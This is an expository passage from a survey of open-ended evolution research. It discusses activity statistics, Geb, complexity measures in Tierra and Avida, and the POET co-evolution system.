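| 3c: unbounded | unbounded | positive | unbounded | Geb, after the 2019 experiment |

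(Some later papers insert a further class, for systems whose activity grows although nothing new arrives, and renumber the top class as 4.)

Under the 1998 definition, a statistic is "unbounded" only if its highest value so far grows at least in proportion to time. This is stricter than the usual meaning. Diversity that grew with the square root of time would eventually exceed any limit, but it would still count as bounded.

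Bedau and colleagues measured the biosphere using two fossil catalogues, one covering 7,111 families from all kingdoms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. They counted families instead of species because the records are more complete. Over roughly the last 570 million years, despite the mass extinctions, diversity showed an unbounded upward trend, new families kept appearing, and mean activity stayed bounded. Echo did not get beyond class 2 at any setting they tried.

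The comparison is not quite even, though, because the biosphere has no shadow run. Bedau and colleagues argued that it doesn't need one, since a badly adapted family would probably have died out before leaving fossils. Channon reports that researchers generally accept this argument. Researchers also have more fossils from recent periods than from older ones, which could produce some of the apparent rise in diversity. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged this bias and left it for later work.

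They also anticipated Stepney and Hickinbotham's later objection that statistics about a fixed kind of component can't directly register a new kind. They answered that big innovations usually leave traces at other levels. For example, a count of cell types would have jumped when multicellular life arose, even if nobody had thought to count organisms.

The first attempt to beat the test came a year later, when Maley built a series of toy models in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*. The first model just spread random genotypes across an empty grid. Its diversity grew steadily, but so did its shadow's, because the model had no selection. In the third, parasites spread over a grid of unchanging hosts, and a parasite did better the more of its 32 bits matched its host's. Diversity, mean activity and new activity all rose.

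Maley counted this as unbounded evolutionary activity and took its "underwhelming success" as a sign that the definition was missing something. The model matched bits to a fixed pattern, which few people would consider comparable to the biosphere's evolution. But its new activity was still lower than its shadow's, and Maley had to assume that it would eventually exceed the shadow's. Channon rejected the claim of unbounded activity in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, partly for this reason and partly because Maley had stopped the model while it was still filling its grid.

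### Channon's corrections

By then, Channon had applied the original test to his own simulation, Geb, which passed. He responded by looking for faults in the test.

One fault was that the shadow starts out identical to the real population but drifts away from it. After a million steps of random selection the two have little in common, so the shadow no longer shows what chance would do to the real population. Channon addresses this by taking a snapshot at regular intervals, every 1,000 steps in Geb, and then resetting the shadow to match the real population. The shadow then shows only what random selection would do over the next 1,000 steps.

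The other change is to subtract the effect of chance separately for each component. At each snapshot, a component gains a point if it is present in the real run but missing from the shadow, and loses a point in the reverse case. Otherwise its score stays the same. The running total is its *normalised activity*, which still counts as zero whenever the component is absent from the real run.

Suppose we follow two genes over five snapshots, and both are present in the real run at the end.

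| | Present in real run | Present in shadow | Normalised activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene X | 5 times | 4 times | 1 |
| Gene Y | 3 times | once | 2 |
| Total activity | 8 (raw) | | 3 (normalised) |

Raw total activity is 8 and normalised total activity is 3. Normalising also reverses the ranking of the genes. X is older, but random selection would have kept it almost as well, whereas selection seems to be doing more to keep Y. If Y had been missing at the fifth snapshot, its activity would have been zero, and the totals would have been 5 and 1.

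This method also gives a threshold for deciding when a component has proved useful. If a gene makes no difference, its normalised activity is as likely to go down as up, so it wanders around zero like the coin-tossing walker from earlier. The most negative score in the run therefore shows how far chance alone can move a gene's score, and Channon uses the same distance above zero as the threshold. The lowest score in any of his runs was above −30, so he set the threshold at 30. A gene counts towards new activity once, at the snapshot where it reaches the threshold.

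### How one unchanging component can fool the mean

A single component that never disappears can raise mean activity forever. Suppose a system always has ten components. One is permanent, and the shadow loses it in half of all intervals, so its normalised activity rises by half a point per snapshot on average. The other nine are continually replaced, and their scores always stay between 0 and 20. After 1,000 snapshots, the permanent component has about 500 points, which adds 50 to the mean. After a million snapshots, it adds 50,000.

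Under the original rule, this system belongs in class 3b as long as some of the newcomers pass the threshold, even though only the age of one component has been accumulating. Channon therefore requires the *median* activity to be unbounded, whereas in this example it never exceeds 20.

Dolson and colleagues call this a drastic improvement but not a complete fix. If six of the ten components were permanent, the median would climb too, even though the other four slots kept turning over as before. They expect this to happen in a stable ecosystem, where selection preserves most species as they are. Their MODES metrics track change instead. They also replace the shadow, which is hard to build for many systems, with a filter that keeps only components whose descendants persist. Channon objects that passing this filter doesn't show that the descendants persisted because of selection.

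*Flow-Lenia* (2025) applies a different measure to a simulated world of moving, lifelike patterns. A component gains activity only when its share of the population rises, and the gain is the square of the rise. If the share goes from 10 to 30 per cent, the component gains 0.2² = 0.04, and if it then stays at 30 per cent it gains nothing. This stops a permanent component from accumulating activity just by persisting. But a component that rises and falls in a regular cycle gains activity at every rise, so the rock-paper-scissors players from earlier could accumulate it indefinitely.

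Stout and Spector (2005) tested the classification by trying to get plainly unlifelike systems into the top class. By Channon's account, they tried populations that changed only by random drift, populations evolving towards a fixed goal, and populations whose goal changed at regular intervals. None reached the top class, and Stout and Spector thought normalising each component was especially important to this.

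Their explanation is that a simple goal allows novelty or persistence, but not both. Useful genes last under a fixed goal, but new ones stop being needed. Moving the goal creates a need for new genes, but the old ones then lose their value. To pass the corrected test, a system must keep making new adaptations useful without making the old ones useless. This is good evidence that the test is hard to pass by accident. It is weaker evidence that a system with many permanent parts could not do so, which is the case that worries Dolson and colleagues.

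### What happens in Geb

Geb is a world of 20 by 20 cells in which an agent that walks off one edge reappears on the opposite one. Each cell holds at most one agent, which limits the population to 400. An agent can turn either way, move forward, or mate with or kill the agent in front of it. Geb has no fitness function. Agents die when others kill them or when a newborn takes their place, so all selection comes from what other evolved agents do.

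A small neural network controls each agent. Its inputs are the outputs of other agents' networks within a block of 7 by 7 cells, so agents respond only to one another's signals. The network grows during the agent's life, following rules encoded in the agent's genotype, a string of bits. Each rule can change a neuron, add a second one and specify the links between them.

Every agent in the first generation has the one-bit genotype 0, which is too short to contain any rule. When two agents mate, the program cuts their genotypes at points one bit apart, joins a piece of each and flips one bit. Genotypes can therefore get longer, and eventually some contain rules. Most of the rules in a long genotype never affect the network. Channon counts only the rules that do as components, ignoring the parts of a rule where mutations often make no difference, so a component in Geb is roughly an active gene.

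For the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps of a typical run, crude strategies dominate, such as always moving forward and killing. Then a more successful species takes over. In every run Channon had seen, its members turned in tight circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time. They also used one another's signals as a stimulus, so a group kept each other spinning. An attacker had to time its approach exactly or spiral in faster.

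Agents that Channon calls rebels appeared next. They picked up the signals that the spinning agents used to keep each other going, turned to face those agents, held their direction and tried to kill and mate. Counts of agents killing and mating suggested that further species followed.

Channon ran the stricter test on 20 runs. In the typical run he describes, normalised total and median activity kept rising for about eight million steps, and new activity stayed positive. Diversity was bounded, as he expected in such a small world, so Geb fell into class 3b. Before the corrections, when the shadow was allowed to drift, median activity had risen in both the real run and the shadow, and he could draw no conclusion about the difference between them.

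Five of the 20 runs did not follow this pattern. In three of them the population effectively died out, and in two the only surviving species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes these failures to the small population, which has room for only one or two species at a time. After a similar failure in an earlier set of runs, he introduced a few agents from other runs, and they quickly displaced the sterile species. That result supports his explanation, but the claim that Geb passes still applies only to most runs.

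### The 2024 procedure and the search for a second system

Channon later combined these methods into a five-step procedure for testing whether a system shows the first Tokyo category of open-ended evolution, the continual appearance of interesting new entities and interactions:

1. Calculate raw total activity, and stop if it levels off.
2. Add a shadow that resets after each snapshot, and normalise each component.
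3. Check that normalised total and median activity are unbounded and that new activity stays positive.
4. Raise the system's physical limits and check that diversity and complexity rise with them.
5. Measure how fast they rise.

By 2024, only two artificial systems, Geb and a simulated ecosystem by Pichler, had passed the first step without continuing input from people or nature. Only Geb had passed the third.

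No result published since then appears to have added another. The 8 runs of de Pinho and Sinapayen's simulation that had seemed open-ended passed the first step, but no run passed the third. Normalised activity fell below zero, which means the genes present had turned up more often under random selection than under the simulation's actual selection. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that random selection allowed more diversity.

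Other systems have come closer by their creators' standards. In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) describe a family of simulations in which patterns compete and a hash function scores them. The function turns a pattern of any size into an essentially arbitrary number, so there might always be a larger pattern that scores higher. In the latest version, connected patterns of cells compete on a grid, and the winner copies itself into the loser's place. Horiguchi and Sayama report unbounded growth of complexity, by which they mean the size of the patterns that copy themselves.

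In their newest experiments, they also counted how many different patterns had replicated. Unlike a shadow run, neither this count nor pattern size separates what selection favours from what chance would preserve. Large patterns also have a built-in advantage, because the program chooses competitors by picking occupied cells at random and so picks large patterns more often. Horiguchi and Sayama found that in a much larger world this feedback contributes to a runaway takeover by large patterns. Their result doesn't show that Hash Chemistry passes the activity statistics test that Geb passed.

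Showing more activity than a shadow does not establish that a system is open-ended either. Andras (2017) found significantly more activity in a world of cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to their neighbours, than in its random shadow. This shows adaptation, but not whether the activity would level off, and Andras claimed only that such worlds have the potential for open-ended evolution.

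### Raising Geb's limits

The Geb program limits diversity through the size of the world and the number of neurons an agent may have. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019), Channon raised these limits to test whether Geb has what David Ackley calls *indefinite scalability*. A system has this property if, each time it reaches a ceiling, more space or memory gives it a higher one. In practice, the claim means only that no final ceiling has appeared yet, so anyone making it should say how far the tests went.

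Channon ran Geb 20 times for every combination of world length (10, 20, 40 or 80 cells) and neuron limit (20, 40, 80 or 160). The longest runs took years and involved billions of reproductions. He measured an agent's complexity as its number of different active genes. For each combination, he averaged the complexity of the most complex agent in the population over steps two million to three million of all 20 runs.

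When Channon raised the neuron limit without enlarging the world, or enlarged the world without raising the neuron limit, complexity approached a ceiling. When he increased both together, complexity kept growing in proportion to the logarithm of the scale. He fitted a line for each of three ratios of world length to neuron limit, and the logarithm accounted for between 74 and 86 per cent of the variation among runs.

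The two flat results rule out some uninteresting explanations. If extra neurons merely let useless genes pile up, complexity should have risen when only the neuron limit was raised. If a larger population merely gave Channon more agents to choose the most complex one from, complexity should have risen when only the world size was increased.

His formula for the combined effect uses a smooth version of the minimum, softmin(x, y) = −log(e^−x + e^−y), where x and y are the logarithms of world length L and neuron limit N. This simplifies to log(LN/(L + N)). With both limits at 20, the fraction inside the logarithm is 10. Doubling both limits raises it to 20, the same value it approaches if the world stays at 20 and the neuron limit grows without bound.

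Because diversity now rose with the limits, Channon moved Geb to class 3c.

### What logarithmic growth costs

Complexity that grows with the logarithm of scale has no upper limit, but further growth soon takes an enormous amount of computation. Suppose the most complex agent has 10 + 2 log₂(scale) active genes, which is roughly one of Channon's fitted lines with rounded numbers. Doubling the scale, which means doubling both the world length and the neuron limit, then adds two active genes.

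| Scale | World length | Maximum population | Neuron limit | Active genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 40 | 12 |
| 8 | 80 | 6,400 | 160 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 10,240 | 105 million | 20,480 | 30 |
| 1,048,576 | 10.5 million | 110 trillion | 21 million | 50 |

Going from 10 genes to 12 requires room for another 300 agents, while going from 48 to 50 requires room for another 82 trillion. Nematode worms, mice and humans each have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the scale would have to be a number about 3,000 digits long to reach that many.

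Channon did a similar calculation with the fitted line itself, 10.17 + 1.87 log₂(scale), for a world 80 million cells long, with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents and at least 160 million neurons for each. The most complex agent would have about 53 active genes. He added that this doesn't necessarily conflict with life on Earth, which has far more organisms, including 4–6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and other prokaryotes. But if we extend the line to a population of that size, with the number of neurons scaled to match, we still get only about 100 active genes.

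These extrapolations go far beyond the evidence. The line is based on only four scales, from 1 to 8, and a power law drawn through its two ends would differ from it by less than 0.3 of a gene at the scales in between. At Channon's imaginary scale, that power law would give about 290 genes instead of 53. So the experiment doesn't show how complexity would grow in a vastly larger Geb, although both figures are tiny for a population of quadrillions. Channon describes finding a system whose complexity grows faster than this as a grand challenge for the field. He suspects that such a system may involve major transitions, or evolution that improves its own capacity to evolve.

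### Nobody can see what Geb evolves

Channon acknowledged Geb's main weakness in 2006, writing that as the simulation runs, it becomes "difficult (impossible in practice) to understand or even identify novel behaviors". He could explain the spinning agents and some of the simpler rebels by reading their neural networks, and he has also reported agents that follow, flee and mimic. But he could not explain many of the rebels' networks, and he could say only that the species after the rebels resembled the earlier ones but were different.

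The evidence that Geb keeps innovating after its early stages is therefore almost entirely statistical. Genes last longer than chance predicts, and new ones keep passing the threshold, but nobody knows what most of them do for their agents. They might support an endless series of new tactics, or endless small adjustments to a few old ones. The activity statistics would look much the same in either case, because they show that a gene persists but don't explain why.

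In 2024 Channon argued that researchers should check the statistics against visible behaviour, partly because doing so might expose a flaw in the test. He had earlier suggested giving the agents bodies that evolve along with their brains, as Karl Sims did in the 1990s with virtual creatures in a simulated physical world. Researchers could then watch how the agents moved instead of having to decipher their neural networks.

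## Complexity in Tierra and Avida

The organisms in Tierra and Avida are easier to study than Geb's neural networks because each one is a short computer program. Researchers can print a program, remove one instruction at a time and see what stops working. They can then measure the organism's complexity by counting the instructions it needs to function.

### Tierra and its parasites

The ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra around 1990. He wrote an 80-instruction program that only copies itself, and placed it in a block of computer memory. The processor runs each program in turn for a short time. Copies sometimes contain errors. When the memory fills up, the system deletes programs to make room. Ray set no task, so a program succeeds only by leaving copies.

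When every program gets the same share of processor time, short ones have an advantage. A program of 40 instructions has half as much to copy as one of 80, so it can produce offspring about twice as fast. Selection therefore removes any code a program can do without.

Some programs even lost the code for copying themselves. A jump in Tierra leads to the nearest stretch of code that matches a given pattern, rather than to a numbered address, and that stretch can belong to another program. Ray's best-known parasite, only 45 instructions long, jumped into a neighbour's copying code and used it to copy itself. Resistant hosts evolved in response, and so did hyperparasites, which took over a parasite's processor time and used it to reproduce. Some hyperparasites were "social", meaning that several had to cooperate to reproduce.

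Nobody had programmed any of these strategies, which together form an autocurriculum. Yet, as noted earlier, every run of Tierra eventually reached stasis.

### Counting the sites that carry information

Programs in Tierra and Avida can carry instructions that do nothing, so length is a poor guide to their complexity. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) instead measures *physical complexity*, the amount of information that a genome holds about its environment. The paper estimates this from how much each site, or position in the genome, varies across a well-adapted population. Organisms with a mutation at an essential site die out, so the survivors all have the same instruction there, while sites that make no difference come to vary as mutations accumulate.

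The variation at site i is its entropy:

H(i) = −Σ pⱼ(i) log_D pⱼ(i).

Here pⱼ(i) is the share of the population that has instruction j at that site, and D is the number of possible instructions. The entropy is 0 if every organism has the same instruction and 1 if all D instructions are equally common. The physical complexity of a genome with ℓ sites is its length minus the entropy of all its sites:

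C = ℓ − Σ H(i).

Suppose a genome has 100 sites, of which 40 are the same in every organism and 60 are completely random. Each random site has an entropy of 1, so the complexity is 100 − 60 = 40. Adding 50 more random sites would increase the length and the total entropy by 50, and the complexity would still be 40. Many sites fall between these extremes. If 14 of 28 possible instructions work equally well at a site, its entropy is log₂₈ 14, or about 0.79, and it adds 0.21 to the complexity.

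This measure avoids the earlier problem with noise, since a random genome scores zero instead of the maximum. A genome's score also depends on its environment. Adami and colleagues give the example of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides*, whose complexity is a little under a million base pairs in our nasal passages and close to zero almost everywhere else, because it can't survive there.

The formula treats sites as independent, which they often aren't. If two sites must hold the same instruction but any instruction will do, each looks random on its own. The formula then gives the pair a complexity of 0, when it should be 1. Adami and colleagues tried to correct for this by testing programs with up to eight mutations at once. In one Avida run with genomes of 100 sites, they compared the dominant programs before and after a major improvement, which were 203 generations apart. Complexity rose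 from 49.4 to 55.0. Their estimates of the gain ranged from 3.0 to 6.4 instructions, depending on whether they allowed for interactions between sites and whether they counted beneficial mutants as well as neutral ones.

They also argued that physical complexity can't fall in a large, asexual population if the environment and genome length stay fixed and an organism's fitness depends only on its own code. Given enough time, mutations will scramble every site that can vary harmlessly, so entropy will be as high as selection allows. After that, a mutation that destroys useful information will lower fitness and disappear, so a mutation that spreads must keep the information the same or add to it.

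Even where this argument holds, it doesn't show that a system is open-ended, because the complexity of a genome with 100 sites can never exceed 100. Complexity can also fall if the environment changes, if the organisms reproduce sexually or if the population is small.

### Longer programs that were no more complex

Tierra doesn't meet those conditions, because a program's success depends on its neighbours. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Russell Standish (2002) measured how complexity changed in a Tierra run where programs received processor time in proportion to their length, which removed the advantage of being short.

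Standish ran pairs of programs against each other in a faster simulator and grouped those that behaved alike, which left 26 distinct kinds. For each kind, he estimated how many other programs would behave the same way. The fewer there are, the more of the code matters. A site where all 32 possible instructions work equally well adds nothing to the complexity, and a site where only one works adds a full instruction.

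The run lasted six billion instructions. Within the first 1.4 billion, the longest programs grew from 80 instructions to 526, but complexity did not increase.

| Program length | First appeared (millions of instructions) | Estimated complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 236 | 359 | 63.8 |
| 397 | 3,321 | 34.3 |
| 38 | 5,104 | 26.2 |

None of the 26 kinds scored higher than the 80-instruction program present at the start. All nine that first appeared after two billion instructions scored below 44. Being long no longer put programs at a disadvantage, but they gained nothing from using the extra space.

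This was only one run, and Standish notes that it wasn't especially long. Complexity might take much longer to build up in the unused code. His full calculation took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many machines. Counting the sites that can't change without altering the program's behaviour is much simpler and took about three hours. This count was a good substitute in most cases, though the full estimate was as much as 58 per cent higher.

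Ray later ran a version of Tierra across the Internet to give his programs a richer environment. He hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago. His team got multicellular programs to survive under mutation, but Standish reports that their complexity did not grow.

### How Avida rewards computation

Avida is a similar system from Adami's group, but its programs can earn extra processor time by doing calculations. Each program has its own grid cell and simulated processor. When it reproduces, its offspring overwrites the contents of another cell. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* criticises this design because Avida's programs don't interact directly, so experimenters have to impose tasks to prevent stagnation. In Tierra, interactions between programs supply the tasks.

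The usual tasks are logic functions. A program reads strings of 32 bits, combines them and outputs the result. If all 32 bits are correct for a rewarded function, the program runs faster. Only one of the 26 instructions, "nand", does any logic. It gives 0 if both input bits are 1, and 1 otherwise. A program has to build every other function by combining nands with instructions that read, move and write data. The reward doubles with each additional nand that a function requires.

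| Function | Fewest nands needed | Processor speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU ("equals") outputs a 1 wherever its two inputs agree. For example, 1100 and 1010 give 1001. A program receives each function's reward only once in its lifetime, and the rewards multiply together. A program that performs all nine functions therefore runs 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times faster than one that performs none.

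### How a complex function evolved

Richard Lenski, who started the *E. coli* experiment mentioned earlier, used this set-up to study how evolution produces features that need many parts working together. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but perform no logic functions. They ran each population for about as long as the original program would take to go through 16,000 generations, and checked whether EQU evolved.

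| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

EQU never evolved when the simpler functions were not rewarded, even though those populations produced more distinct programs. They produced about 21.5 million on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded.

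The 360 populations in the middle row show that the evolution of EQU didn't depend on one particular route. Lenski and colleagues removed the reward for each simpler function in turn and for each pair, which gave 36 lists of rewarded functions, and ran ten populations under each list. EQU evolved at least once under every list. It evolved somewhat less often than when all the functions were rewarded, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

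Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful line of descent in full. EQU first appeared after 111 steps, counting only the generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. The mutation at step 110 destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genotype, but the next mutation in one of their descendants produced EQU. When they reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. The evolution of a complex function can therefore depend on a mutation that is harmful when it first appears.

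That first EQU program had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the function. The program also needed 22 of those 35 for simpler functions, so EQU had evolved mostly from parts that were already useful.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had biased the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that Darwin's theory requires useful intermediate stages. This is a good explanation of how complex features arise, but the experimenters had also chosen the final stage in advance. The lineage they traced was performing all nine rewarded functions by step 306 of 344, and after that no new function could earn it a reward.

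### Four measures and a filter

The four MODES measures that Dolson and colleagues proposed all depend on first discarding mutants that are about to disappear.

The *persistence filter* keeps only organisms that still have descendants after t generations. The program labels every organism alive at a given moment, and offspring inherit the label. After t generations, the program checks which labels remain and calculates the measures from the genotypes of the original organisms with those labels. It also reduces each genotype to its informative sites. To find them, it replaces one instruction at a time with a blank that does nothing, and counts the site as informative if fitness drops.

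The four measures are:

- **Change:** the number of genotypes passing the filter now that did not pass at the previous check.
- **Novelty:** the number passing now that have never passed before.
- **Complexity:** the largest number of informative sites in any genotype that passes.
- **Ecology:** the diversity of the genotypes that pass, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each genotype's share.

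Suppose the only genotype to pass is A at the first check, B at the second, A again at the third and C at the fourth. Change is 1 at each of the last three checks, while novelty is 1 for B, 0 for the return of A and 1 for C. A difference between the two scores shows that the population is cycling through old solutions, like the rock-paper-scissors players from earlier. For ecology, four equally common genotypes score 2 bits, but if one makes up 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the score is only about 0.24 bits.

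Knocking out one site at a time can miss code that has a backup. In the 2003 experiment, one evolved program seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, although the shortest program Lenski and colleagues could write by hand had 19. Parts of the evolved program were redundant, so removing either copy alone did no damage. Dolson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can make a fragile program look more complex than a robust one.

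### Persistence is not adaptation

The objection from Channon, that a lineage can pass the filter even if selection did not favour it, is more serious.

In a population of 1,000 equally fit organisms, some will leave no offspring by chance, and eventually the whole population will descend from one of the original 1,000. That organism passes the filter through luck. A longer filter can't completely solve this problem, because any surviving population must have had ancestors. In a well-mixed population of N organisms without selection, it typically takes about 2N generations for everyone to descend from one individual. Dolson and colleagues set t equal to N in their main Avida tests, so several equally fit lineages could often pass together. Selection shortens the time to a single common ancestor, which makes the filter work better in practice.

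Dolson and colleagues' own tests include a case of the kind that worries Channon. They tried the measures on simple bit strings evolving towards a fixed goal, where there is little to discover. By the end of the runs, novelty had stopped in all but one of the ordinary populations, but it continued when the mutation rate was high. They attribute the continued novelty to random drift, which kept new lineages alive long enough to pass the filter.

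Reducing genotypes to their informative sites helps, because a mutation in useless code no longer creates a new genotype. But if a mutation replaces one useful instruction with another that works equally well, the measure still counts the result as new. Dolson and colleagues accept that the measure includes some drift and regard this mainly as an advantage, since drift can be an important part of evolution. Including drift is reasonable for comparing two versions of the same system, but it means that positive novelty in MODES does not show that new adaptations are still appearing.

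### What MODES found in Avida

Dolson and colleagues tested Avida in an empty environment, where programs could improve only by copying themselves more efficiently, and in one that rewarded the nine logic functions. They did 30 runs in each environment at each of three population sizes (500, 1,000 and 2,000).

| Measure | Empty environment | Nine rewarded functions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | rose quickly, fell, then levelled off | still rising at the end |
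| Change | about one genotype per check, slowly falling | generally higher |
| Novelty | declined slowly | declined slowly |
| Ecology | low | low |

The graphs of novelty and change looked almost identical, so the populations were rarely returning to old genotypes. Dolson and colleagues suggest that novelty declined because beneficial mutations became harder to find. They attribute the low ecology score to each environment having only one niche.

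The fall in complexity in the empty environment seems to conflict with the argument that complexity can't decline in a fixed environment. Dolson and colleagues suggest that selection for faster copying favoured simpler code. If a neater copying routine does the same job with fewer essential instructions, a program can get fitter while the number of sites that matter falls. The earlier argument doesn't seem to cover this possibility. However, the two results are not directly comparable. MODES counts the informative sites in one organism, while physical complexity measures variation across a population. Adami and colleagues also kept the genome length fixed.

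### What "Avida stalls" can mean

Standish writes that Tierra and Avida produce a rich diversity of organisms at first but "ultimately peter out". For Avida, whether this is true depends on the measure. Complexity levels off in an empty environment, but with nine rewarded functions it was still rising when the runs ended. Novelty slowed in both environments but did not stop. Dolson and colleagues also cite earlier work by Michael Wiser in which fitness in Avida increased indefinitely.

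The number of rewarded functions is limited to nine. After a population has evolved all of them, it can improve how it performs them, but it can't gain another rewarded function.

Fitness also has a ceiling under the rules of the 2003 experiment. It is the total reward multiplied by copying efficiency, which is the program's length divided by the number of steps it needs to reproduce. The reward can't exceed 2²⁵, and efficiency can't exceed 1 because a program needs at least one step to copy each instruction. Fitness therefore can't exceed about 34 million. The ancestor took 189 steps to copy 50 instructions, an efficiency of 0.26, so better copying alone could raise its fitness less than fourfold. Fitness may still keep rising throughout any experiment that is practical to run.

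Avida populations stop evolving new functions while their fitness is still rising, because they keep getting better at the functions they already have. Researchers could therefore reasonably disagree about whether Avida has stalled, depending on whether they plot fitness or list the functions.

### Why a flat-looking curve can mislead

Dolson and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for judging from a graph whether a measure was bounded. Anything that grows ever more slowly will look flat on a long enough graph, whether or not it has a limit. The two curves below illustrate the problem. The logarithm of the number of steps, t, grows forever, but 5.14t/(t + 2,857) never exceeds 5.14.

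| Steps | Curve with no ceiling | Curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| 10,000 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 30,000 | 4.48 | 4.69 |
| 100,000 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.00 | 5.13 |

Between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, the curves stay close together. With noisy data, most people looking at that part of the graph would say both were levelling off. Fitting each formula to the whole run uses the early data, where the curves are very different, and a longer run would separate them again. Dolson and colleagues therefore recommend fitting curves, as the York group did.

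However, a fit can only show which of the formulas tried works best, and only over the range of the data. If Avida's fitness is still far below its ceiling, a curve with no ceiling may well fit best, even though the rules impose one. It therefore helps to check what a system's rules allow before extrapolating from its data.

Dolson and colleagues also didn't follow their own advice when they assessed complexity in Avida. They concluded from the shape of the graph that complexity "appears to continue increasing" with nine rewarded functions. It hadn't levelled off by the end of the runs, but the data don't show whether it was approaching a limit.

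### Putting parasites into Avida

Luis Zaman and colleagues later brought Tierra's parasites into Avida, in work described in the online encyclopedia of the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL). A parasite can infect a host only if both perform the same logic function, and it then usually takes 80 per cent of the host's processor time. A function that earns a program a reward can therefore also expose it to infection, so the function's value depends on which parasites are present.

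The hosts became more diverse than they were without parasites, and more complex than the researchers would have expected from a simple arms race. This suggests that the reward list alone doesn't determine how complex Avida's programs become, and it partly answers the criticism that the programs don't interact. But the finding concerns the hosts' final complexity and doesn't show that complexity would have kept rising.

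## POET: environments and agents that evolve together

Avida's programs stopped gaining functions when they reached the end of a list that people had written, whereas POET generates its own tasks. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a population of obstacle courses, each with its own simulated walker that learns to cross it. The system adds new courses as the walkers improve, and a walker that has learned something useful on one course can replace the walker on another.

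The walker moves through a two-dimensional world on two legs, with motors at the hips and knees, and a small neural network controls it. At each time step the network receives 24 numbers (ten distance readings of the terrain and 14 measurements of the body, such as its speed and joint angles) and sets the four motors. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the attempt. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

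### How a run proceeds

A run starts with one flat course and one untrained walker. POET then repeats the steps below, though it creates courses and moves walkers only at intervals.

1. Any course whose walker scores at least 200 can reproduce. POET copies the course's description, changes some of its numbers at random and gives the new course a copy of the parent's walker. One batch contains up to 512 new courses.
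2. Each copied walker tries its new course. A score below 50 means the course is too hard, and a score above 300 means it is too easy. POET discards both kinds. This test is the *minimal criterion*.
3. POET ranks the remaining courses by novelty, which is the average distance between a course's numbers and those of the five most similar courses, past or present.
4. Starting with the most novel course, POET tries all the current walkers on it, assigns it the best one and applies the minimal criterion again, in case that walker finds the course too easy. Only a few courses enter from each batch. Once the population is full (at 20 courses in the main experiment), the oldest ones leave.
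5. Every walker trains on its own course.
6. POET tests every walker on every other course, both as it is and after one step of training there. If a visitor outscores the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

POET trains its walkers with *evolution strategies*. It makes 512 slightly altered copies of a walker's network, scores them and moves the original towards the alterations that did well. Most other reinforcement-learning methods could replace evolution strategies here.

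The minimal criterion comes from an earlier system by Brant and Stanley, in which mazes evolved alongside programs that solved them. A new maze survived only if an existing program could solve it, so mazes could become harder only by drift. POET, by contrast, accepts a course on which the best walker scores 50 and relies on training to raise that score to the required 230.

### What transfer contributes

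Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on each from scratch, using the same training method and five attempts per course. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. The new walkers had learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle, because falling carries a 100-point penalty and standing still carries none.

Wang and colleagues also tried a gradual curriculum, in which a walker began on flat ground and the obstacles grew step by step towards those of a course that POET had solved. The walker received as much training as POET had used on that course and all its ancestors. They graded the target courses by three thresholds: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6 wide and a roughness of at least 4.5. (The standard hard version of this walking task uses 2, 3 and 1.) The curriculum often succeeded on courses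 that met one threshold but failed on those that met two or three.

These comparisons favour POET, because every target was a course that POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some analysis after the fact is hard to avoid when a system has no target of its own. Comparing POET with and without transfer is fairer, because both versions invent their own courses. POET solved courses that met all three thresholds in every run with transfer, but in none of the three runs without it.

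One example shows how transfer helps. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET created a variant of its course with small stumps and copied the walker into it. The copy kept tripping over the stumps until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, the upright walker moved back to the flat course and replaced the crouching one. After further training it scored 349 there, while the crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training and no transfer.

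In these runs, a visitor replaced the resident in about half of all transfer tests. Many of those replacements were probably mistakes, since scores vary by chance and a visitor had to win only once. A later version required the visitor to beat the resident's best score from its last five evaluations, both before and after a little training on the new course. The replacement rate fell from 50 to 22 per cent, and POET produced courses of the same variety and difficulty with about 80 per cent of the computation.

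### Why the first version had to run out

In the main experiment, five numbers described every course: its roughness, the smallest and largest gap width, and the smallest and largest stump height. A random seed then placed the individual obstacles. POET could not generate an overhang or a staircase of uneven steps, because no setting of these numbers produces one.

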